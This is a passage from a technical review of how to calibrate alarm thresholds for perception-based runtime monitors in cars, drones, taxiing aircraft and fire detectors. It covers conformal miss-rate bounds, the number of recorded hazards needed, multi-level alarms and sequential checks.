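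Failures were also far more common in these tests than hazards are on the road. The policies that Park and colleagues monitored failed in 16% to 60% of runs, and 58% of the runs that Podolinsky and colleagues recorded on their 218 simulated tasks failed. Podolinsky and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate a minimum precision, the share of alarms that are real. With a 20% cap on false alarms and at least 35% of failures caught in time, that minimum is 71%. In the running example, only about 0.6% of one-hour drives contain a hazard, so the same two limits would guarantee a precision of only 1%.

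Capping false alarms at 1% of normal drives does better. If minutes are independent, about 60 of 10,000 one-hour drives would include a hazard, and a monitor with a threshold of 3.59 would catch 17 of these. It would also raise false alarms in 99 normal drives, so about one alarm in seven would be real.

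## How many recorded hazards are needed to bound the miss rate?

A team can bound the miss rate by applying the rank argument to hazards instead of normal segments. It records M hazards, sorts their scores and sets the threshold low enough that a new hazard scores below it with probability at most ε. With 19 recorded hazards, for example, the team can set the threshold at the lowest score. A new hazard scores lower than all 19 with probability 1 in 20, so the miss rate is at most 5%.

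This works for any monitor, as long as new hazards are exchangeable with the recorded ones. But it puts no limit on false alarms, and recorded hazards are scarce.

### Calibrating on hazards alone

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, developed this method for systems that warn a driver or a robot's operator. Restated for a score that rises with danger, their algorithm works as follows:

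1. Collect cases whose outcome is known, keep the M cases that turned out to be unsafe, and compute the monitor's score for each.
2. For each new moment, count how many of the recorded hazards have a higher score, breaking ties at random.
3. Add one to this count and divide by M + 1. Call the result q.
4. Raise an alarm if q is at most 1 − ε.

The monitor stays silent only when nearly all recorded hazards score as more dangerous than the new moment. Apart from ties, this rule is the same as setting a fixed threshold near the bottom of the recorded hazard scores.

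A new hazard is equally likely to have any of the M + 1 ranks, and the monitor stays silent at fewer than ε(M + 1) + 1 of them. The miss rate is therefore at most ε + 1/(M + 1). The 1/(M + 1) term appears because ranks are whole numbers, and a team has to subtract it from its target miss rate before setting ε.

With 30 recorded hazards, the correction is 3.2 percentage points, so a 5% target leaves an ε of 1.8%. The threshold is then the lowest of the 30 scores, and the monitor misses a new hazard only if it scores below that, which has probability 1/31, or 3.2%. With 300 hazards, the correction is only 0.3 points. The threshold is the 15th-lowest score, and a new hazard falls below it with probability 15/301, or just under 5%.

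Normal segments don't affect the threshold, so the calibration data can contain a much higher proportion of hazards than real driving does. Luo and colleagues tested this by deleting safe cases from their data, and the results hardly changed.

### What 30 or 300 hazards can support

If the target miss rate ε is too strict for the number of recordings, the monitor has to raise an alarm almost all the time. Luo and colleagues prove this for any rule that uses only the rank of the new score among the M recorded hazards. If there is even one rank at which such a rule raises no alarm, it misses at least 1/(M + 1) of hazards. When 1/(M + 1) is more than ε, the rule can meet the target only by sometimes raising an alarm regardless of the score.

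Suppose the rule uses the score with probability γ and otherwise always raises an alarm. Its miss rate is at least γ/(M + 1), so keeping the miss rate at or below ε requires γ to be at most (M + 1)ε. Its false-alarm rate is therefore at least 1 − (M + 1)ε. Luo and colleagues suspect that this limit holds for every rule whose guarantee makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. A team could avoid the limit by assuming the scores follow a bell curve, but the guarantee would then depend on the assumed tail.

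The table shows how often the car in the running example would brake in normal minutes, averaged over possible sets of recordings. The entries marked "at least" come from the limit above.

| Miss target | 30 recorded hazards | 300 recorded hazards | Hazard scores fully known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 9% | 8.8% |
| 1% | at least 69% | 27% | 25% |
| 0.1% | at least 97% | at least 70% | 54% |

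Bounding the miss rate at 0.1% requires at least 999 recorded hazards, and Luo and colleagues recommend collecting about 50% more than that. One car would have to drive without stopping for 19 years to encounter 999 hazards. A fleet of 100 cars, each making five one-hour drives a day, would take about 11 months if someone recognised every hazard.

The last column shows that more recordings would not make this target practical. Even with complete knowledge of the hazard scores, the car would brake in more than half of all normal minutes, because the scores of hazards and normal segments overlap. By the cost rule, a 0.1% miss target makes sense only if one miss is as bad as 1.2 million false alarms. For both error rates to be 0.1%, hazards would have to score about 6.2 on average instead of 3.

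These guarantees hold on average across calibration sets. With 30 hazards and the threshold at the lowest score, the true miss rate exceeds 5% for about one calibration set in five and 9.5% for one in twenty. To guarantee the miss rate with high probability, the umbrella algorithm again needs 59 recorded hazards for a 5% target and 2,995 for a 0.1% target.

Luo and colleagues argue that the number of recorded hazards needed for such a high-probability guarantee grows with 1/ε², which comes to about 600 for a 5% target. Their calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that ignores how little a rate near zero can vary. The umbrella algorithm needs only 59 hazards because its exact binomial calculation takes this into account.

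### Tests on driving and grasping

Luo and colleagues tested their algorithm on two datasets of recorded driving, nuScenes and Lyft. A network called Trajectron++ predicted how other road users would move, and the score depended on how close it predicted they would come to the car, with those in the car's direction of travel counted as closer. A case was unsafe if another road user actually came too close. The test therefore covered errors in predicting movement, not objects that a detector had missed.

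The nuScenes calibration sets contained 50 to 70 unsafe cases and the Lyft sets about 50. The miss rate, averaged over 100 random splits of the data, stayed within the bound and within one or two percentage points of the chosen ε. The false alarm rate was well below 1% on nuScenes. This is a good result for so few hazards, although in the running example a false alarm rate of 0.5% would still mean about 50 needless stops a week.

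Luo and colleagues' other test used a network that estimates whether a robot gripper will pick up an object. At a 5% miss rate the monitor flagged 11% of successful grasps, and at 10% it flagged 4%. They then mixed more and more random noise into the score. The miss rate stayed within its bound every time, but false alarms rose. With a purely random score, the monitor flagged 90–95% of successful grasps. A random score can't distinguish failures from successes, so catching 95% of failures means flagging about 95% of all grasps.

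A guaranteed miss rate is not evidence that a monitor is good, because any score can meet the guarantee. Only the false-alarm rate at the threshold that meets the guarantee shows whether the score contains useful information.

### An aircraft that loses the centreline

In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) extended the algorithm to whole runs and connected the alarm to a fallback. They simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the centreline. They trained the network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings.

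Each run began in clear weather and had a one-in-three chance of worsening conditions after 13 to 19 seconds: darkness, rain, snow, motion blur or image noise of varying severity. The monitor was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. Sinha and colleagues trained it on the same clear mornings and used its error in rebuilding each image as the score, since it rebuilds unfamiliar images badly. They counted a heading error of more than 7 degrees or a position error of more than 1.3 metres as a perception fault.

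The aircraft braked to a stop when the monitor raised an alarm. This fallback needed only the aircraft's speed, which sensors other than the camera measured reliably. At every step, the controller planned a normal path and a fallback path, allowing for perception errors up to the fault limits, and chose only actions that kept the fallback safe. The aircraft could therefore stop without leaving the runway as long as the alarm came no later than the first fault.

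Sinha and colleagues calibrated the monitor with one score from each run that had a fault, taken at the first faulty moment. The monitor misses a fault only if it raises no alarm at any check up to and including that moment. This can't be more likely than raising no alarm at that moment alone, so the guarantee for single scores also covers the whole run. Repeated checks can only reduce misses, though they add false alarms.

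Their bound on the miss rate is

ε + 1/(M + 1) + D,

where M is the number of calibration runs with a fault. D is the total variation distance between the first faults in calibration and those in deployment. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For example, suppose one fault in ten in deployment is of a kind that never occurred in calibration and the others match perfectly. D is then 0.1, and a 5% bound becomes 15%.

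Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tightly bound D without further assumptions. To remove D, they drew the calibration and test weather from the same distribution. They also recorded the calibration runs with the same controller and a perfect monitor that had access to the aircraft's true position, because the fallback could otherwise change which situations the aircraft got into.

The alarm was calibrated on 100 runs and tested on 900. The miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting. False alarms, counted as runs in which the aircraft stopped but no fault ever occurred, were close to zero even at a miss target of 5%. In a test with a 10% target, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those that stopped would have failed without the alarm.

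These results show that a few dozen faults can be enough when the score separates them clearly from normal operation. Only about 33 of the 100 calibration runs would have had worsening weather, and some of it was mild. The false-alarm result is harder to apply to a car on the road. About 600 test runs had clear weather throughout, and even if none of them had a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 0.5% of runs.

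### Failures flagged by a person

People can recognise some hazards that nobody can define. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had someone watch simulated flights of a small drone and stop any that looked unsafe. Their monitor compares the drone's current state or camera image with those recorded when the person stopped a flight. A closer match to any one of these failures gives a more suspicious score. An improved version also accounts for how close the current state is to recorded safe flights.

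This score is built from the recorded failures, so split conformal prediction would need a separate set of failures for calibration. Feldman and colleagues prove that their monitor can use the same failures to build the score and calibrate it. They measure the distance from each recorded failure to the nearest other one, sort these distances from shortest to longest, and set the alarm distance to the one at rank (1 − ε)(M + 1), rounded up. Including a new failure could only shorten these distances, since it might be closer to a recorded failure than any of the others are. Because the distances are measured without it, the monitor raises alarms slightly more readily than necessary.

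In Feldman and colleagues' test with camera images, a person stopped 45 of 200 drone flights because the drone seemed unlikely to pass through a gate. The researchers built the monitor from 30 of these failures and 100 safe flights, and repeated this for 20 random splits. The average miss rate stayed within the target with all four of the image compression methods they tried. With only 30 failures to build from, the simple statistical method of principal component analysis gave fewer false alarms than two more powerful models, a trained autoencoder and a large pretrained image network.

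To choose a target, Feldman and colleagues multiply ε by the share of all runs that become unsafe. The product is an upper limit on the probability that a run becomes unsafe without a warning.

In the running example, a car driven without interruption for a year meets about 53 hazards. To allow one missed hazard a year, the miss rate must be at most about 1.9%, which by the same calculation takes at least 52 recorded hazards. At that miss rate, the car would also brake in at least 18% of normal minutes. In general, a team that wants no more than one miss in a given stretch of driving needs about as many recorded hazards as that stretch contains.

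### Fire, smoke and the average of both

*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) takes its alarm from the perception network itself but calibrates it in the same way. Two public detectors, YOLOv8n and YOLOv5s, draw boxes around possible fire or smoke and give each box a confidence. In the simplest version, an image's score is the highest confidence among its boxes.

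At a fixed threshold of 0.5, YOLOv8n missed 17.3% of images with fire or smoke and YOLOv5s missed 8.4%, so a confidence of 0.5 evidently means something different for each detector. When Sandireddy calibrated the thresholds on such images for a target miss rate of 5%, the typical threshold was 0.277 for YOLOv8n and 0.420 for YOLOv5s.

The test covered both detectors, three ways of turning boxes into a score, and miss targets of 10%, 5% and 1%. The average miss rate over 200 random splits of 4,306 images met the target in all 18 combinations. It varied by about one percentage point from split to split, so the miss rate from a single calibration could still exceed the target. The detectors raised false alarms on 1.2–3.0% of images without fire or smoke at the 5% target, and on 6.7–21.9% at the 1% target. All of these scores had an AUROC of at least 0.990, which did not indicate how many false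 alarms the 1% target would cause.

The highest false-alarm rates came from a scoring rule that ignored very small boxes, on the assumption that they are mostly noise. Some of the hardest images contained only a distant fire or a thin plume of smoke, so without the small boxes, the threshold had to fall almost to zero to flag those images.

The 5% figure is also an average over categories with different miss rates. With the simplest score, the detectors missed less than 1% of images with both fire and smoke and at most 5% of those with fire alone, but 8.2% and 8.6% of those with smoke alone. Sandireddy notes that faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire, which makes these misses especially serious for an early-warning system.

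A monitor could meet a 5% target for the average miss rate and still miss every case of a hazard type that makes up one in twenty of all hazards. Calibrating a separate threshold for each type would prevent this, but each type would then need at least 19 recordings for a 5% target. Applying the smoke threshold to an image would also require already knowing that the image contains smoke. To protect every type, the monitor would have to use the lowest of the separate thresholds for every image, which would cause more false alarms. Thresholds by weather or time of day are easier to apply, because the car can often measure those conditions independently.

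### Hazards that leave no trace in the score

Some of the missed fires and smoke plumes in Sandireddy's test scored 0.00 because the detector drew no box, even at a confidence of 0.001. Only a threshold of zero would catch these images, and it would raise an alarm on every image.

Perception monitors have the same problem when a hazard looks normal. An autoencoder may accurately reconstruct an image of a street that looks empty only because a pedestrian in grey is in front of a grey wall. Suppose 2% of hazards in the running example produce the same scores as normal segments. To meet a 5% miss target, the car then has to brake in 12% of normal minutes instead of 8.8%. For a 1% target, the figure rises from 25% to 55%, because the threshold has to drop into the middle of the normal scores to catch half of these hazards.

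The remedy is a different monitor, such as one that uses another sensor. More recordings of the same kind would only measure the problem more precisely. A few of the apparent misses may also be labelling errors. In one of Sandireddy's examples, the supposed smoke is a plume from a power station's cooling towers. When the target is strict, a few wrong labels can determine the threshold, so checking the lowest-scoring hazards by hand is worthwhile.

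### Hazards missing from the recordings

All these guarantees assume that new hazards resemble the recorded ones. The way a team finds hazards can break this assumption. Suppose the team learns of hazards only when an existing monitor raises an alarm at a threshold of 2.27. That monitor misses 23% of hazards, and none of these enter the calibration set. If the team then calibrates for a 5% miss rate on the recorded hazards, the true miss rate is about 27%. To avoid this, the team has to find hazards by means that don't depend on the monitor, such as crashes, interventions by a safety driver, or human review of randomly chosen minutes, though random review alone finds very few.

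Staged and simulated hazards avoid this bias but may be too easy to detect. If they score 4 on average and real ones score 3, a threshold calibrated to miss 5% of staged hazards would miss 26% of real ones. Sinha and colleagues' bound includes a distance term for this difference, but the term is 0.38 here, so the bound would allow a miss rate of up to 43%. Calculating the term also requires the distribution of real hazard scores, and a team that knew this distribution wouldn't need staged hazards.

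Feldman and colleagues tested how much such mismatches matter. They calibrated on 25 collisions with a 5% miss target and varied how often the drone started on each side of a room with obstacles. When the recordings contained no collisions from one side, the miss rate rose sharply as that side became more common in the test. When a quarter of the recorded collisions came from that side, the miss rate stayed near 5% for every mixture, although the guarantee allowed a far higher rate. For this monitor, having every kind of failure in the recordings mattered more than having them in the right proportions.

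Recorded hazards can also become out of date when a team acts on them. Feldman and colleagues changed their drone's controller so that it steered away from all states the monitor considered unsafe. The share of flights that ended in a collision fell from 52% to 32%, but the remaining collisions happened mostly near the corners of obstacles, outside the region the monitor had learned to flag. When the drone instead flew normally until an alarm and then returned to a path known to be safe, the share fell to 14%. Similarly, after a carmaker retrains its perception network on recorded hazards, the remaining hazards are probably different, and the monitor needs new recordings to be calibrated for them.

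People may also disagree about what counts as unsafe. Feldman and colleagues suggest building a monitor from each person's labels and checking whether it catches the failures the other person flagged. If it doesn't, the system can raise an alarm whenever either monitor does. This applies both people's standards but increases false alarms.

### Misses that happen together

Luo and colleagues argue that an average bound suits individual drivers, who will rarely face more than one collision, so they have little reason to care whether misses are correlated. They concede that it may be much less reassuring to a company with a large fleet. As with false alarms, one unlucky calibration set would affect every car in the fleet.

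Conditions on the road can also cause many misses at once. Suppose 5% of hazards occur in dense fog, and the monitor misses all of them but catches everything else. Its average miss rate is 5%, but on an evening of dense fog it misses every hazard the fleet encounters.

Luo and colleagues report that correlated misses did not appear in their data. Across 100 random splits of the Lyft recordings, the variance of the miss rate stayed below 0.003, which they describe as very low. At an ε of 4%, however, the variance was 0.0019, which is a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points, larger than the miss rate itself. This spread is not evidence of correlation either, because chance alone would produce roughly the same spread with about 50 unsafe cases. The test could hardly have detected correlation, because Luo and colleagues took one trajectory from each scene and shuffled the trajectories.

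A high-probability guarantee would protect the fleet against an unlucky calibration set, but not against a higher miss rate in fog. To detect that, the company would have to count misses separately for each kind of weather, with enough recorded hazards in each.

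## When do several alarm levels work better than one?

With a single threshold, a car responds to a score just below it as if there were no hazard and to a score just above it as if there were an emergency. Many cars could respond in between, such as by slowing down for a minute, which causes little delay and prevents part of the harm. Giving this milder response its own threshold lowers the expected loss if the response prevents enough harm relative to the delay it causes.

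### The cost rule with three responses

In the running example, a needless stop costs 1 and a missed hazard costs 1,000. Now let the car slow down as well, again with invented costs:

| Response | Cost in a normal segment | Cost in a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 1,000 |
| Slow down | 0.1 | 200 |
| Stop | 1 | 0 |

As with two responses, the car should choose the response with the lowest expected cost. If p is the probability of a hazard, continuing costs 1,000p on average, slowing costs 0.1 × (1 − p) + 200p, and stopping costs 1 − p. Continuing and slowing cost the same when 800p = 0.1 × (1 − p), which gives a p of about 0.0125%. Slowing and stopping cost the same when 200p = 0.9 × (1 − p), which gives about 0.45%. These probabilities correspond to scores of 1.57 and 2.77, so the car should slow down between those scores and stop above 2.77.

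| Per 10,000 segments | Stop at 2.27 | Slow at 1.57, stop at 2.77 |
|---|---|---|
| Needless stops | 117 | 28 |
| Needless slowdowns | 0 | 549 |
| Chance that the car continues in the one hazard | 23% | 7.7% |
| Chance that it only slows in the hazard | none | 33% |
| Total expected cost | 349 | 226 |

The expected loss per segment falls from about 0.035 to 0.023, although the car now slows in 5.5% of normal segments. Part of the reduction comes from slowing itself, because a car that could only slow would have an expected loss of 319 with a threshold of 1.57, compared with 349 for a car that can only stop.

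### When the middle response is not worth having

Let c be the cost of slowing as a share of the cost of stopping, and r the share of the harm that remains when the car slows in a hazard. If a miss costs as much as M needless stops, slowing is the best response when the odds of a hazard are between

c / ((1 − r) × M) and (1 − c) / (r × M).

This range exists only if c + r is less than 1, as in the example, where c is 0.1 and r is 0.2. The limit is 1 because slowing has to do better than stopping at random. A car that stops at random in a tenth of suspicious moments and otherwise continues incurs, on average, a tenth of the penalty of always stopping and prevents a tenth of the harm. Slowing with the same penalty is useful only if it prevents more than a tenth of the harm.

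| Cost of slowing | Harm left in a hazard | Scores at which the car slows | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 200 | 1.57 to 2.77 | 226 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 1.94 to 2.69 | 295 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 1.73 to 2.46 | 303 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 2.21 to 2.34 | 347 |
| 0.5 | 500 | never | 349 |

In the fourth row, the middle level still exists, but it saves less than 1%, so it is hardly worth building. A response that has half of each effect of the full response, as in the last row, never saves anything.

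Moderate braking often does better than that. A car that slows by 30% loses about half its kinetic energy and has more time to stop. But *When Stopping Fails* (2026) points out that the usual fallback for automated vehicles assumes less motion means less risk. This holds only if the surroundings can adapt to a slow or stationary vehicle, so the table's zero for stopping in a hazard is optimistic. If a stopped car still suffered harm worth 100 in a hazard, the stopping threshold would rise from 2.77 to 3.00.

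The same condition applies to systems that adjust their response continuously. Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, combine three warning signs into a risk score between 0 and 1: departure from the planned curve, closeness to a collision, and unusual laser scanner readings. Above a threshold, the car follows a weighted average of the driving network's command and a safer one, such as a speed cap. The weight on the safer command grows with the risk. If half the weight caused half the disruption and gave half the protection, blending would have no advantage in expected loss over a sharp switch, although it might give a smoother ride. It has that advantage only where a partial correction prevents a disproportionate share of the harm.

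A combined score can also limit the choice of threshold. Wasif and colleagues define theirs as 1 − (1 − w₁r₁) × (1 − w₂r₂) × (1 − w₃r₃), where each r is the strength of one warning sign and the weights w add up to 1. They intend a single strong sign, such as an imminent collision, to be enough to raise the score, but one sign alone can raise it only as far as its weight. With equal weights, an imminent collision alone would give 0.33, and all three signs at full strength would give 0.70. A threshold of 0.5 would then miss an imminent collision if the other two signs were absent.

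### Looking again before deciding

The middle response can also be a request for more information. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow studied pattern-recognition systems that can refuse to classify an input and instead pass it on, for instance to a person. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of t, the best rule is to refuse whenever the most likely class has a probability below 1 − t. With two classes, refusing can reduce the expected loss only if t is less than one half. This is the condition c + r < 1 with c = r = t, because a refusal has the same loss whichever class is true.

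Chow's rule gives the refusal a fixed price and leaves open what happens next. Abraham Wald's sequential test, which he published in 1945, includes the next step. It multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive observations and compares the product with two limits. If α is the acceptable false-alarm rate and β the acceptable miss rate, the test works as follows:

1. Raise the alarm when the product reaches about (1 − β) / α.
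2. Dismiss the suspicion when the product falls to about β / (1 − α).
3. Between these limits, take another observation.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. For a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 1%, the limits are 990 and about 0.01. In the running example, a first score above 3.80 would raise an alarm and one below −0.03 would clear the segment. About half of all normal segments would need a second look.

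The lower limit also solves a problem with the monitors in an earlier section that accumulate evidence over a whole run. Their evidence shrinks so far in normal driving that a new fault takes a long time to register. A monitor that clears the suspicion at the lower limit and resets its evidence to 1 avoids this delay. However, α then applies to each test, and a long drive contains many tests.

Suppose a segment scores 2, so the car slows and obtains a second, independent score. By the cost rule, the car should return to full speed if the two scores add up to less than 3.07, and stop if they add up to more than 4.27. If the segment is normal, the car has an 86% chance of returning to full speed. If the segment is hazardous, the car has a 3% chance of returning to full speed and a 77% chance of stopping. Slowing is therefore worth more than the protection it provides by itself, and a team that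 plans a second check can justify a slightly lower threshold for slowing. Most of this advantage disappears if the second score repeats the errors of the first, as it might if the camera took another picture in the same glare. A different sensor or viewpoint would be a better check.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that uses a second model to check alarms raised by the first. A small, fast language model turns a description of the scene into a list of numbers, and the anomaly score measures how far these are from the numbers for scenes the drone has met in normal operation. The threshold is the 95th percentile of the normal scores. When a scene exceeds it, a larger language model assesses whether the anomaly is dangerous and chooses between carrying on and landing somewhere else. In the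 meantime, the drone follows a path from which it can still reach every available landing site, which generally slows it down.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the landing site that the larger model chose. A planner that ignored the delay in getting an answer succeeded in 23% of them, and one that looked for an escape only after the danger was confirmed succeeded in 15%. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for the answer, but in measurements with the drone's own computer, GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average when it reasoned step by step. A car at 72 km/h would cover almost 380 metres in that time. GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds but was less accurate. In a test on written descriptions of unusual scenes, it intervened in 28% of the harmless ones, and GPT-4 in 10%. Much stronger language models have replaced both since 2024, but the controller still has to allow for the longest possible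 delay.

GPT-4 also intervened in 89% of the dangerous scenes. Suppose a second check with these error rates ran whenever the score in the running example passed a threshold of 1.645, and its errors were unrelated to the score. The car would catch 81% of hazards with about 50 needless interventions a week, compared with 66% for the score alone at the same false-alarm rate. However, it would slow down needlessly about 500 times a week while waiting for the second check.

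### Entering and leaving a level

With several levels, a score that hovers near a threshold can make the car change its behaviour repeatedly. For example, if glare raises the average normal score to the slowing threshold of 1.57 and successive scores are independent, the car switches between full and reduced speed about 30 times an hour.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which sets a lower threshold for leaving a level than for entering it. If the car enters the slow level at 1.57 but leaves it only below 0.57, it switches 14 or 15 times an hour in the glare, and it spends 76% of that time slowed, compared with 50% before. Hysteresis is mainly useful in difficult stretches like this, because it does little about the isolated high scores that cause most alarms in ordinary driving. There, it has almost no effect on the number of switches but raises the share of normal minutes in which the car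 slows or stops from 5.8% to 7.4%.

A minimum hold time keeps the car in a level for a fixed period, even if the score changes. This can improve comfort, and in robots with two controllers it can also help prevent instability, because rapid switching can make a robot unstable even when each controller is stable on its own. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a delivery robot designed for pavements about two metres wide. A neural network normally steers the robot, but a simpler controller with known safety limits takes over when the network's next command would take the robot out of the region where the simpler controller can keep it safe. The network takes over again only if its next command is safe and a minimum time has passed since the switch. There is no minimum wait before switching to the simpler controller.

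Hold times add a lot of needless slowing when false alarms are frequent. If the car in the running example stayed slow for at least five minutes after each alarm, it would be slow in 23% of normal minutes. Each needless slowdown would be about five times as bad, so the slowing threshold should rise from 1.57 to about 2.11, unless the extra slow minutes also prevent harm.

Some systems don't need these measures. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) simulated a robot with several safe controllers and found that the strength of its hysteresis had no systematic effect on how well it followed its path. The robot switched between safe controllers only when that shortened its recovery, which was enough to prevent rapid switching despite noisy measurements. How far ahead the robot predicted its own motion mattered much more.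 It broke its safety limit with the shorter horizons and stayed within it with the two longest.

Designers can also make an alarm level harder to trigger. *Dual Stress* (2026) compares navigation monitors that raise an alarm at the first high reading with ones that wait for six in a row. Wasif and colleagues smooth their risk score and limit how quickly the car's response can change. Both methods delay the response to real hazards, so they suit a mild level better than an emergency stop. Uber's one-second pause before braking, described earlier, delayed the most urgent response.

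Some alarms latch, meaning they stay on until someone clears them. This is sensible after a stop, because the score may fall only because the car has stopped moving. *Automated vehicles* (2026) examines how a remote operator helps a stopped vehicle get going again. On the hard shoulder, the risk is only slightly above the accepted level, so the operator has time to think. If the vehicle has stopped in its lane, the operator has to decide whether to move it slowly to the shoulder, perhaps with a partly defective driving system. Sometimes both staying and moving carry an unacceptable risk. A team weighing the disadvantages of a stop should include the operator's work and the danger of being stopped or moving again, which can easily outweigh the disadvantages of braking.

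A machine can sometimes recover without an operator. In *Robust Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework*, Shahna, Mustalahti and Mattila (2026) tested a 6,000 kg off-road robot that brakes when it detects a fault or inconsistent position estimates, then switches to a safe-return mode. It recovered on its own after the researchers injected faults. This approach needs a safe place to return to, which a car in a tunnel may not have.

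### Graded alarms for people

TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, has used two alarm levels for decades. A traffic advisory prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and prepare. A resolution advisory instructs them to climb or descend. Pilots are not supposed to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, so an unnecessary one causes little disruption. Both levels depend mainly on the estimated time until the aircraft are closest. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Introduction to TCAS II* (2011), traffic advisories come 20 to 48 seconds before that point and resolution advisories 15 to 35 seconds before it, with longer times at higher altitudes. Above 20,000 feet, the crew normally has 13 seconds between the two. Close to the ground, the system gives no resolution advisories because the manoeuvre could be dangerous there.

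Experiments on graded alarms have had mixed results. In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) gave people a tracking task and a second task of deciding whether a set of numbers contained a signal. An automated monitor indicated how likely a signal was, by colour or by synthetic speech. The researchers found that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load.

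Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared graded alarms with on-off ones. With graded alarms, people trusted the system more, responded to more alarms and did better on both of their tasks. They did best when they could also check the underlying data. With on-off alarms, checking the data improved their responses to alarms but harmed their other task. Checking did not harm the other task when alarms were graded, perhaps because people could save their checks for the uncertain cases.

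*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, the study of student pilots mentioned earlier, found no benefit from three alert levels over two. These studies used such different tasks and alarms that we can't tell why their results disagree. None of them could reproduce a hazard that occurs once a week, because laboratory sessions are too short.

When hazards are this rare, splitting the alarm into levels makes the stronger alarm right more often and the weaker one right less often. In the running example, one stop in 49 is for a real hazard, compared with about one in 150 with a single threshold, which should help a person take the stronger alarm seriously. But only about one slowdown in 1,700 is for a real hazard, and a driver who received these as warnings would soon learn to ignore them. It seems better for the car to slow down by itself and alert the driver only for the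 stronger alarm.

### Error limits for several kinds of hazard

The levels so far reflect how likely a hazard is. A team may also want to grade the response by severity, for example by stopping for a pedestrian but only slowing for debris that might damage a tyre. The team would then aim to limit errors in which a hazard gets too weak a response.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Neyman-Pearson Classification for Prioritizing Severe Disease Categories in COVID-19 Patient Data*, developed a method for this problem. They sorted patients into severe, moderate and healthy, and limited two errors: treating a severe case as anything milder, and treating a moderate case as healthy. Applied to a monitor, with n held-out hazards of each kind, a cap α on each error and an acceptable probability δ of breaking each cap, the method works as follows:

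1. Train two scores. The first is the estimated probability of a severe hazard, and the second is the estimated probability of a moderate hazard divided by that of a normal segment.
2. Apply the umbrella algorithm, described earlier for normal segments, to the first scores of the held-out severe hazards. This gives an upper limit for the stopping threshold, at which the probability of breaking the cap is at most δ.
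3. Choose a stopping threshold within this limit. Remove the held-out moderate hazards that already pass it, since the car will stop for them anyway. Let u be the share that remain.
4. Replace the cap on moderate hazards with the looser α / (u + 2/√n), reduce δ very slightly, and apply step 2 to the second scores of the remaining moderate hazards. This gives the slowing threshold.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with other stopping thresholds, and keep the pair that causes the fewest unnecessarily strong responses on further held-out data.

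In step 4, the looser cap is safe because the removed hazards can no longer be missed, and the term 2/√n allows for sampling error in the estimated share. If too few moderate hazards remain, the method applies step 2 to all of them with the original cap.

Wang and colleagues compared this method with reading each threshold directly off an ROC curve, using 1,000 simulated datasets with 500 cases of each kind and both caps at 5%. In the worst 5% of datasets, the ROC method gave more than 7.4% of severe cases too mild a label. The corresponding figure for the new method was at most 4.8%. The ROC method also labelled 9–10% of healthy cases as moderate, compared with 3–5% for the new method, because it ignored the moderate cases that had already passed the first threshold and so made the second threshold stricter than the cap required. The new method also controlled these errors on real data from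 864 patients, with every classifier and set of patient measurements the researchers tried.

*HNPclassifier* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents software for any number of ordered classes and reports tests with more than three. The search in step 5 grows quickly. With five classes and 60 candidate values for each threshold, there are 216,000 combinations. The software can skip the search and set every threshold at its upper limit, which keeps the guarantees but may cause more unnecessary responses.

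The procedure is simpler when a perception monitor produces only one score. Any hazard that passes the stopping threshold also passes a lower slowing threshold, so step 4 has nothing to correct, and the team can apply the umbrella algorithm separately to each kind of hazard. If both values of δ are 5%, the probability that both caps hold is at least 90%. If the slowing threshold is above the stopping threshold, the middle level is unnecessary and the car stops for both kinds of hazard.

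Separate scores require more care with false alarms. *Dual Stress* tunes 15 simple detectors so that each raises false alarms in at most 10% of harmless scenarios, then combines them into a monitor that raises an alarm when any detector does. The monitor's false-alarm rate can be well above 10%. Levels on one score avoid this problem, because the lowest threshold alone determines the share of normal segments that trigger any response.

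The main obstacle is collecting enough data. With α and δ at 5%, the method needs at least 59 hazards of each kind beyond those used to train the scores. If one hazard in ten is severe, a team would have to record about 590 hazards to obtain 59 severe ones. In the running example, a single car would need more than 11 years of uninterrupted driving to record that many.

### The price of extra levels

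Thresholds based on costs also need data, and a lower threshold is harder to locate because fewer hazards score near it. A team would have to record about 350 hazards to observe ten within 0.1 of the slowing threshold, compared with 164 for the single threshold of 2.27. The slowing threshold doesn't have to be precise, though, because setting it 0.3 too high or too low raises the expected cost by only about 7%, which preserves most of the benefit.

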